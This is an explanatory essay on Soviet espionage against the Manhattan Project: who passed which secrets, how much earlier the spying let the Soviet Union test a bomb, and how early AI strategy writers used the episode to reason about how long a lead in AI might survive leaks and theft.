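# Soviet atomic espionage as an analogy in early AI strategy writing

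## What did Soviet spies take from the Manhattan Project?

During and just after the Second World War, Soviet intelligence sought the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. Agents inside the project passed research reports, plant drawings and finally the design of a bomb to Moscow. In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb. From about 2008 to 2022, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence drew on this episode. They expected AI to matter as much as nuclear weapons had, and they wanted to know whether a project building it could keep its secrets, how long it would stay ahead of its rivals, and what drawbacks secrecy would have.

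The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote a detailed history of the bomb with AI in mind. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) covers the science, the budget, the secrecy and the spies. Its account of the spies relies almost entirely on a 1995 book by the American author Richard Rhodes. Historians have since read many of the Soviet records, which show that Ord got some dates wrong, as well as his identification of one spy.

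The main new source is a set of notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, copied by hand from the KGB's atomic file in the mid-1990s. The English version is *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (2007). The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, was a rival of the KGB (then known by other initials) and also spied on the project, but very little has come out of the GRU's archives, which leaves a large gap.

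### Two routes to a bomb

Every atomic bomb needs fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium-239), whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons. When enough of it is brought together (a critical mass), a chain reaction starts. This has to happen quickly, because a critical mass that comes together slowly heats up, expands and stops reacting before much of it has split.

Nearly all the difficulty in building a uranium bomb is in getting the uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers need enormous plants to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. The bomb itself is fairly simple. In a gun-type design, like the Hiroshima bomb's, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and the two together exceed the critical mass.

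Plutonium is easier to produce than bomb-grade uranium but harder to detonate. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract. But reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, an impurity that tends to start the chain reaction before a gun can bring the material together. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, therefore had to develop the implosion design, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay written on a fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, explains that squeezing helps because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a core at twice the density needs only a quarter of the material. The explosives had to act as lenses, focusing the blast inward, and a device at the centre, the initiator, had to start the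 reaction. The Nagasaki bomb and the first Soviet bomb both used this design.

Most of the American programme's money went to producing fissile material. It spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, of which Ord attributes 60% to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium separation plants, 20% to Hanford in Washington State, which made the plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and construction took up about two thirds of the labour over the whole programme.

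These shares are a poor guide to where the thinking was hard. Ord distinguishes "grind", progress that money and less skilled labour can buy, from "insight", which depends on a few very able people. All the scientific work on the project came to about 8% of the cost, yet he doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without three particular experts. The distinction matters for espionage because a spy can carry out an insight on paper but could not have taken the industrial plants at Oak Ridge.

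### The spies

John Cairncross had the earliest access. The historian John Earl Haynes recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that Cairncross had been a Soviet agent since the mid-1930s and by 1940 was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised Britain's atomic work. Cairncross copied the papers Hankey received. He moved to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park in August 1942, according to *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* on the history blog Coldspur.

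Klaus Fuchs was the most important spy. A German communist and theoretical physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, he joined the British programme in May 1941, and the GRU recruited him that August. In late 1943 he went to New York with a British delegation to work on uranium separation, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. He then spent two years at Los Alamos from August 1944. He first passed on information about separation, including fifty pages at a single meeting in March 1944, and later information about the bomb. When he had no copy of a document, he wrote out the equations and data from memory before the meeting, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. After the war he headed the theoretical division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, and continued spying.

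Theodore Hall, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, was nineteen when he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in October 1944. Looking for a contact while on leave in New York, he went to the office of a Soviet film company, whose director sent him to a war correspondent for a Russian-language newspaper. The correspondent took his written report, and a college friend, Saville Sax, carried a second copy to the Soviet consulate.

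David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos from August 1944, made models of the explosive lenses. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of industrial spies in New York, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth, at the end of that year. Greenglass supplied sketches and a 22-page description of the bomb. Klehr and Haynes (2019) note in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that he also supplied a piece of the triggering mechanism.

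Two other spies worked outside Los Alamos. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian branch of the project from 1943 to 1945, gave the Soviets reactor data and tiny samples of uranium, including 162 micrograms of uranium-235. George Koval was born in America, trained as an engineer in Moscow and returned to the United States as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him and, luckily for the GRU, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge in 1944 and later at a site in Ohio. Ord credits Koval with passing on details of the initiator, probably in 1945, but Haynes warned the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that much of what has become public about Koval may be unreliable.

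Ord also lists "Perseus", an unknown physicist who supposedly handed over 237 summaries of secret American papers in the spring of 1943. Perseus almost certainly did not exist, so any papers that did reach Moscow in early 1943 came from someone else. Klehr and Haynes trace him to memoirs that KGB officers published in the early 1990s, and conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and whom nobody had yet publicly accused. The evidence against Perseus emerged in 1995, the year Rhodes's book came out, and that timing probably explains how he got into Ord's list. Ord names Lona Cohen as one of Perseus's couriers, but the KGB file describes her as on her way to New Mexico to meet Hall.

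Klehr and Haynes used FBI files to identify a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer. He was an army technician who worked at Oak Ridge and then at Los Alamos until 1946, and he defected with his family in the early 1950s. The go-between who handled him claimed that Seborer had passed on the "formula" for the bomb, but a 1947 KGB message described his group as hardly used. What he actually gave the Soviets is unknown, though they decorated him in 1964.

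### Three secrets on their way to Moscow

The first big secret to leak was that a bomb was feasible. In July 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD reported that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough to make one. British officials sent the report to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ord dates Cairncross's summary of the report to September 1941, which would mean that Moscow had it at about the same time as the American physicists, or slightly before.

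The KGB's later review of the case dates the first atomic materials from Cairncross to "the end of 1941". A cable of 1 September 1941 in the Wilson Center's *Venona London KGB* forwards material from a source with Cairncross's cover name, but the codebreakers recovered almost none of the text. It may have concerned something else, so the two dates may not conflict. Autumn 1941 is a safe reading, which puts the leak lag (the time between a discovery and a rival learning of it through spies or leaks) at two to five months. According to the KGB review, Cairncross's papers were the starting point for organising atomic work in the Soviet Union. By April 1942 Moscow was cabling New York seven questions, on topics including separation methods, detonators and German progress.

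The idea of using plutonium took much longer to leak. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that element 94 should work as a bomb material and that a reactor could make it, and they isolated it early in 1941. Soviet scientists had missed the idea. They had also wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator (the substance that slows neutrons). Espionage gave them the idea and corrected the reactor error in March 1943, by Ord's dating, nearly three years after the American insight.

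Ord names Fuchs, with a question mark, as the source for both items. The KGB file suggests a better candidate, whom Ord does not list: Engelbert "Bertel" Broda, cover name "Eric", an assistant to the reactor physicist Hans Halban in Cambridge. Fuchs worked on separating uranium, while Broda worked in a reactor group and could read the American reports that came to Britain under the two countries' exchange of information. The London station sent Broda's first long report to Moscow on 10 January 1943, and two weeks later he met a KGB officer in an Underground station. An internal plan from August 1943 describes him as the main source on both the British and the American work. Vassiliev's extracts do not reproduce the January report, so this identification is an inference, but the timing fits. If it is right, the leak occurred in England rather than in the United States, where Ord places it.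 In 1944 Broda supplied an American reactor design, and when a colleague left him the key to a library of secret reports, the KGB had the key copied.

The implosion design leaked before anyone had tested it. Ord writes that Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of an implosion bomb in October 1944, but the correspondent who met Hall recorded that he explained the weapon as "a kind of cannon within a bomb", which describes a gun-type weapon. Hall's written report may have contained more, but the notebook does not show that he described implosion that autumn.

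Fuchs looks like the earlier source. The KGB lost contact with him for months after his transfer to Los Alamos, until its courier Harry Gold, an American chemist, found him at his sister's house in February 1945. Fuchs gave Gold working notes, and on 2 March the New York station reported that Fuchs was in charge of work on an "internal explosion" that would set off the chain reaction. Ord's table has an entry for March 1945 in which the Soviets learn from an unknown source that implosion might be useful. That source was very probably Fuchs's notes.

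Gold collected material from Fuchs and Greenglass in New Mexico and delivered it in New York on 11 June 1945. By Gold's account, it included the actual design of the bomb, and Fuchs told him to expect a test around 10 July, six days before it took place. Ord dates Fuchs's detailed information to October 1945, which is four months too late, though he may be referring to a further batch that Fuchs gave Gold on 19 September. The US government's official history of the project, published in August 1945, left out implosion, so the Soviets had to get it from spies. According to The New York Review of Books, some of the scientists who built the first Soviet bomb later conceded that they had depended on American designs.

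### Why one copy of the design was not enough

A stolen design was useful to the Soviets only if they trusted it. Soviet intelligence had to consider that a source might be exaggerating, or that the FBI might be feeding it a design for a bomb that would not work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the men in charge of the Soviet project also worried because they expected that they could be killed if the first test failed.

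The Soviets took reassurance from agreement between people who had come to espionage separately and saw the bomb from different positions. Fuchs was a senior theorist, Hall a junior physicist and Greenglass a machinist. In the spring of 1945 Sax visited Hall and brought back his notes, copied onto a newspaper in milk as invisible ink. An officer in New York had to develop and transcribe them, and could not read a few words. On 4 July the station reported that technical information on the bomb from all three men largely overlapped.

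By Soviet estimates, spies took about 10,000 typewritten pages of material from the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the same figure, citing a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev. Much of the material dealt with industrial plant. Russell McNutt, an engineer with the firm that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, supplied drawings from New York but refused to move to Tennessee. Haynes argues that this kind of material let the Soviets avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans, and historians often estimate the time saved at a year or two.

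In a plan from the autumn of 1945, the KGB complained that up to 3,000 pages of its material were sitting barely used in the main Soviet atomic laboratory. The agency had the design but was not well informed about everything else. For example, it learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American general's press conference.

### How the cables exposed Fuchs, and why Hall went free

The spies went undetected for years, until an American codebreaking project called Venona exposed them through coded Soviet cables from the 1940s. By 1949 the codebreakers could read parts of some cables that concerned Los Alamos. One source appeared under the cover names "Rest" and "Charles". Few senior scientists had, like this source, worked first with the Columbia University group in New York and then at Los Alamos, so the FBI soon settled on Fuchs.

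Fuchs was by then at Harwell. The British and Americans did not want Moscow to learn that they had broken its codes, so they needed a confession. An MI5 interrogator told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt, did not reveal how it knew, and let him believe that he might keep his job. Fuchs confessed after several interviews, and the British authorities arrested him in February 1950. The prosecution never mentioned the codebreaking, which stayed secret for decades, as Williams explains in *The Fuchs Case*.

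Fuchs's description of his courier led the FBI to Gold. Agents searching Gold's home found a map of Santa Fe that he could not explain, and he confessed too. He then told them about a soldier he had met in an Albuquerque flat. The soldier was Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Gold could lead the FBI to Greenglass only because the KGB, short of couriers, had broken its own rules of tradecraft by sending one man to two agents at the same laboratory.

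Hall was not on that chain. His couriers were Sax and Lona Cohen, and Cohen vanished from New York with her husband in June 1950. The codebreakers had Hall's name, because the New York station had cabled it to Moscow in November 1944, before he had a cover name. But he never confessed to investigators, and without a confession a prosecutor would have had to produce the decrypted cables in open court. That is the most likely reason nobody charged him. The public learned what he had done when the US government released the Venona decrypts in 1995.

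### Four terms from AI

Writers who apply this history to AI use a few technical terms. Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. An algorithmic insight is an idea or method that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to train. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run their models. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that would occur if AI systems took over AI research.

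## How much sooner did the Soviet Union get the bomb because of spying?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949. The American lead (the time between the first project reaching a capability and the next project reaching it) was about 49 months. Anyone drawing lessons for AI from this history needs to know how long the lead would have lasted without the spies. Most historians who have offered a figure think it would have lasted one to three years longer. Their figures are judgements based on close knowledge of the records, not on a model of how long a country needs to build a bomb.

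### The estimates and the reasons for them

David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, wrote the fullest English account of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West, mainly because its physicists were so good. People usually take this to mean that spying saved two to three years, though his dates allow anything from 16 to 40 months. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he describes a paper in which two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated, much as the MAUD committee did, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the Soviet work before they could publish. Holloway also points out, in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb*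 (1995), that Soviet scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

Richard Rhodes, whom Ord relied on, estimated that spying got the Soviet Union the bomb two years sooner. His main reason was that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait for the official American history, published in August 1945. They could not make full use of those 29 months because their programme had about 20 scientists in 1943 and only a couple of tonnes of uranium.

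Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate, but Rhodes is the only historian he cites for it, so his figure adds little independent support. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, another essay written with AI in mind, repeats Rhodes's estimate of two years and attributes the time saved to different secrets, including implosion.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a much older study by US congressional staff for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the gain at 18 months or more. The staff reasoned that the spies had helped the Soviets avoid the Americans' mistakes. For example, the United States had built three kinds of uranium separation plant before finding that one was far better than the others, and Fuchs knew all about that one. This argument is sensible for the Soviet programme as a whole, but poor for the date of the first bomb, which used plutonium.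 The staff also counted the knowledge of Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, after the test, though they had no proof that he had spied before then.

The historian Michael Gordin is the most sceptical. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) he suggested that the Soviets may have saved no time at all, because they checked and rechecked everything the spies sent. But he thought spying spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Without the stolen design, the project might have been lucky and finished just as soon, or it might have spent years on something that did not work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. The men in charge seem to have agreed. Khariton, who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, copied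 the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Khariton resented the idea that spies had built his bomb, and in *The Khariton version* (1993) he and Smirnov rejected claims that Soviet intelligence deserved the credit rather than Soviet physicists. Many of those physicists had believed that the work was all their own. Kurchatov could not tell them about the espionage, so he passed on stolen ideas as suggestions in meetings and acquired a reputation for remarkable intuition. Their memories are therefore weak evidence about how much the spies contributed.

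We can test these estimates by asking what would have delayed a Soviet bomb without the spies. The plutonium parts for the first bomb were ready only in August 1949, according to Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov. A stolen design therefore saved time only if Soviet scientists would otherwise still have been working on their own design by then. They may well have been. Fuchs told them that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, which they did not know because they had no plutonium to test. Without him, they could hardly have discovered the problem before 1947, because they had no reactor until December 1946. They would then have had to invent implosion, which took Los Alamos about a year with an exceptional group of people.

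But the Soviets were also producing highly enriched uranium by 1950 or 1951. Even if they had failed to make an implosion bomb work, they could probably have tested a gun-type uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952, as Holloway estimated. The main reason to doubt this is that spies had also helped with uranium enrichment.

### How much of the lead the spies removed

Without spying, the American lead would have been the actual 49 months plus the months that spying saved the Soviets. If spying saved them a year, for example, the lead would have been 61 months, and spying shortened it by 12 months, or about 20%.

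| Estimate | Time saved | Lead without spying | Share of lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordin's sceptical case | none | 49 months | 0% |
| Ord | 1 to 2 years | 61 to 73 months | 20% to 33% |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | at least 18 months | at least 67 months | at least 27% |
| Rhodes | 2 years | 73 months | 33% |
| Holloway, as usually read | 2 to 3 years | 73 to 85 months | 33% to 42% |

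Even if spying saved the Soviet Union three years, the United States kept more than half of the lead it would otherwise have had. That is surprisingly good, given that the Soviet Union had the design of the American bomb before the first test.

### Priority and scarce uranium

This is partly because the Soviet government was slow to use the intelligence it had. When the MAUD report reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but as late as May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more people.

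The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to expand the Soviet bomb project. Two weeks later he set up a special committee under Beria, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Even so, the bomb came about two years later than the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised, though it looked alarmingly fast to Americans.

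Holloway thinks the spies would have saved more time if Stalin had listened to them earlier, but Chernyshev thinks this would hardly have helped, because the Soviet Union had so little uranium. Its mines produced 2 tons in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, while the first experimental reactor needed nearly 50 tons and the first production reactor 150. About 73% of the natural uranium the country had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia, which the Red Army did not fully reach until 1945. Chernyshev has the better argument, at least for the war years.

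Captured German uranium made a large difference. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov told Khariton that it had saved them a year on the experimental reactor. Chernyshev quotes the same remark as "several years", which seems too long, since Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Saving a year on the first reactor did not necessarily save a year on the bomb. Still, this one find may have saved about as much time as the lower estimates for all the spying.

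The Americans and British had tried to make the Soviet uranium shortage permanent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, bought up ore, mostly from the Belgian Congo, through an Anglo-American trust. According to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets.

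*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the theft of the bomb design undermined this attempt to control materials, and treats the episode as a warning for governments that try to control AI chips. The Soviets' low-grade uranium ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen implosion design let them use that plutonium in a bomb.

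This is right about the design but doubtful about the ore. By Ord's figures, an American uranium bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. The plutonium route therefore needed more uranium, at least at the start. Soviet uranium-235 was delayed mainly because working separation plants were hard to build. The ore shortage slowed the Soviets on either route, and the stolen design let them use their first plutonium as soon as they had it. The attempt to corner the market would have failed eventually anyway, because uranium turned out to be fairly common. Prospectors in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe later opened more than 50 deposits.

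### What the Americans expected

American officials badly misjudged when their atomic monopoly would end. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin reports three estimates Groves gave in three months. In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviets might need up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet project working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, and probably 20. According to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

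Several physicists made closer estimates. Leo Szilard suggested six years in October 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five, which meant 1951. They had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and knew about the secret uranium purchases. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down. Groves's mistake was to assume that a ruined country could not afford such a project. Stalin was able to force it through regardless of what the population went without.

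The official intelligence estimates became worse with time. In October 1946, analysts who would soon be part of the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated these dates five days before the Soviet test, and Burr (2009) found that it did so again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, but the test came about ten months before the agency's earliest date and nearly four years before its most probable one.

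Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, puts much of the blame on the analysts' confidence about uranium. They estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and assumed that the Soviets would then need about as long as the Americans had. They had better evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, Germany, which was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The whole United States was producing only 3 to 5 tons a year. The Bitterfeld shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts decided this was impossible because they believed the Soviets did not have enough ore.

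Forecasters were also vague about what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who gave that estimate in 1945 were still giving it in 1948.

None of the forecasts allowed for espionage, so they provide a rough check on Holloway's estimate. Bethe and Seitz predicted a Soviet bomb in 1951, and British intelligence expected one by January 1951. Both dates are close to his estimate. But the British had also underestimated Soviet uranium, and hardly anyone foresaw how hard Stalin would drive the project. Forecasters who had understood these things would have named earlier dates, which suggests that spying saved somewhat less time than the comparison implies.

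### Stalin's bomb and the Korean War

Some historians believe that getting the bomb a year or two sooner helped to start the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene, but he agreed in 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, following Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, attributes the change partly to his belief that the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Burr also writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin.

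North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, so a delay of ten months would have put the Soviet test after the invasion. Every estimate in the table except Gordin's is longer than that. The essay argues that the spies mattered even if Gordin is right, because a long delay would have been more likely without them.

The evidence about Stalin's reasons is thinner. Burr relies on an article by Evgueni Bajanov, but the words he quotes from it are about Stalin's confidence in "the Communist bloc's strength", not in the bomb itself. The bloc had grown much stronger when the Communists won the Chinese civil war in October 1949, and American combat troops had left South Korea that summer. Chernyshev reports that the Soviet Union had only 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949, enough for perhaps three bombs, when the United States had 235. Holloway concluded that Stalin did not think the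 test had made his country secure. The bomb probably encouraged Stalin somewhat, but he might well have approved the invasion without it.

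## Why did early writers think an AI lead could survive spying?

Soviet spies had the design of the American bomb before its first test, yet the United States kept its monopoly for four years. Between 2008 and 2014, a few people writing about AI suggested that a country with a lead in AI might gain far more from it than the United States gained from its monopoly. Rivals might be only months behind, but an intelligence explosion could make those months decisive. Most of these writers said very little about spies, so a reader has to piece the argument together from several short texts.

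### What they wrote about spies

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could improve its own system so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, partly because of leaks. He wrote that the more competitors learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it, and the smaller the gaps between them become. He was talking about copying in general, of which espionage is only a small part.

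They discussed theft in connection with whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of particular people's brains. Hanson expected the first firm with cheap emulations to start selling them even if this caused more leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, replied that the firm could keep the emulations on its own computers and sell only what they produced, such as music, books and games, which would make the software very hard to steal. James Miller, another guest, used the Manhattan Project as an example of scale, predicting that governments would spend trillions on "bot Manhattan Projects" once cheap machine workers were in sight.

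*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examines the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, though its abstract does not mention spies. Some people had argued that regulating AI would fail just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed, and Shulman wanted to show how software differs from bombs.

The one clear reference to Soviet espionage is in an abstract that Shulman and Armstrong wrote in 2011 for a book of essays on the intelligence explosion. They list the years in which the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. In their only comment on spying, they note that the Soviet test "benefited from extensive espionage and infiltration of the Manhattan Project". They add that Britain, which came third, had been a formal partner in the project.

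Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In a thread about the debate on the forum LessWrong, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), one commenter argued that Hanson's case did not apply to governments, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets, "as we saw with nuclear weapons". The commenter thought a delay of four years, like the one between the first American and Soviet tests, would give an AI project a very long time to improve its own system. The commenter conceded that software is easier to steal but still held to the argument.

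Early writers who argued that an AI lead could survive spying needed an example of a government staying ahead after losing its secrets. The Manhattan Project is a much better example of this than of keeping secrets, which it did poorly.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the nuclear race with other technology races and introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of the relevant chapter, some readers debated whether the American nuclear monopoly had been such an advantage.

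### From a four-year lead to a six-month lead

The argument starts from the gaps between the nuclear powers. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up even though it had spies in the American project, and Britain took seven after sending scientists to work there. Shulman and Armstrong do not state the inference, but they seem to mean that long gaps are possible even when the follower has a great deal of help.

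Shulman and Armstrong then argue that a gap of this length would matter much more with AI. A government might fund an "AI Manhattan Project" so that, for some months or even years, nobody else had advanced systems, and use its own systems to speed up its research. Rivals only months behind could then be many generations of technology behind. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect any single generation to be decisive, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with its older weapons, including nuclear ones. But they thought that a country many generations ahead could probably disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely, with much smaller losses than the United States would have suffered in preserving its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

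If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is on the same path *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

If nuclear capability had doubled every 24 months (an illustrative figure), the American lead of 49 months would have equaled about two doublings, or a fourfold advantage. An AI project whose capability doubled every three months would have the same advantage over its rival with a lead of only six months. The table gives the factor for other cases.

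| Time to double | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead gives very little advantage if capability doubles every two years, and an enormous one if it doubles every month. So the history of the bomb can at most help us estimate how many months a lead might last, not how much advantage it would give.

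The lead needed also depends on who is ahead. If a country with a fifth of the world's resources became four times as productive relative to everyone else, it would match the rest of the world combined. A small company would need a much larger gain. Grace's group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part, pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. If productivity doubled every three months, a 10,000-fold gain would require a lead of about 40 months, nearly as long as the American atomic lead. The LessWrong commenter therefore had good reason to talk about governments rather than companies.

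Another member of the group objected that a project would not have to outproduce the whole world. It might be enough to control one well-chosen part, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, and the project could also steal what others had made. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had become very productive.

### Fast growth also makes leaks more expensive

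The formula makes the Soviet case less reassuring, because spying that brings a rival forward by *s* months divides the leader's advantage by 2^(*s*/*d*). Rhodes estimates that spies cut the American lead from 73 months to 49. At the illustrative doubling time of 24 months, this would have halved the American advantage, from about eightfold to fourfold. At a doubling time of three months, spies could halve the leader's advantage by saving the rival just three months.

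In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, the first state to run emulated researchers had a lead of only one day. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, he suggested, the emulations might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed within an hour, and to a million times within another hour. After that, a spy could do little for the other side. But a spy who had earlier saved the other side two days of work would have changed which state got there first. On this view, a leaky project could win easily, but it could also lose because of a leak that would hardly have mattered in 1945.

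A lead would also be harder to keep if spies could take the AI system itself. The Soviet Union still had to turn its stolen drawings into a bomb, but a thief who copied an AI system might be able to run it at once on computers he already had. If his copy was one month old and capability doubled every three months, the leader's system would be only 1.3 times as capable, however long the thief would have needed to build the system himself.

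Britain's slow progress supports this reading of the nuclear case. British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, while the Soviets relied on what a handful of agents could pass on, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Knowing how the Americans had built theirs clearly did not determine how soon a country got a bomb. How much it was willing to spend and how quickly it could produce fissile material probably mattered more.

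### How fast could the leader improve?

The leaky lead is therefore only as good as the assumption about growth. Shulman had offered a small model of growth in the 2008 debate. It has three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge about how to design emulations, measured in years of research.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that the project can run on one unit of hardware.

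The project has *h* × *e* researchers, so *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*. As *s* grows, the designs improve and *e* rises, which lets the same hardware run more researchers.

With a fixed amount of hardware, this produces steady doubling only if *e* rises in exact proportion to *s*, which Shulman acknowledged would be a special case. Growth becomes very slow if improvements get harder to find, and it can become explosive if the government gives the project a large share of the country's server farms. The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) assumes steady doubling, so it will overstate the value of a lead when growth is slowing and understate it when growth is explosive.

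Hanson expected researchers to make emulations perhaps thousands of times more efficient fairly easily, after which further gains would come slowly, mostly from many small changes. Shulman replied that a project able to run millions of emulated researchers would make large gains despite diminishing returns, because a few thousand human researchers had been making good progress just before. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how steeply returns diminish, which neither of them could measure in 2008.

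Grace raised the separate problem that, until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly during that period. If so, a project could pull away only after its own systems had taken over most of the research, and any earlier lead might not matter much.

Shulman's model also shows how a lead might survive the theft of the system. In the special case where software efficiency doubles at a steady rate, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the amount of hardware. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every three months, a rival that steals a perfect copy but has a tenth of the hardware will double its software's efficiency only every 30 months. After six months, the leader's software will be about 3.5 times as efficient as the rival's, and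 the leader will be running about 35 times as many researchers.

A rival that stole the leader's AI secrets but had less hardware would stay behind, much as a shortage of uranium kept the Soviet Union behind the United States despite its spying. If the rival had as much hardware as the leader, however, the theft would end the lead.

### Hanson's objection about wartime secrecy

According to the LessWrong commenter, Hanson had answered the nuclear comparison by calling the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly. Governments had also tried to restrict the spread of encryption and supercomputers, but the restrictions had not worked for long.

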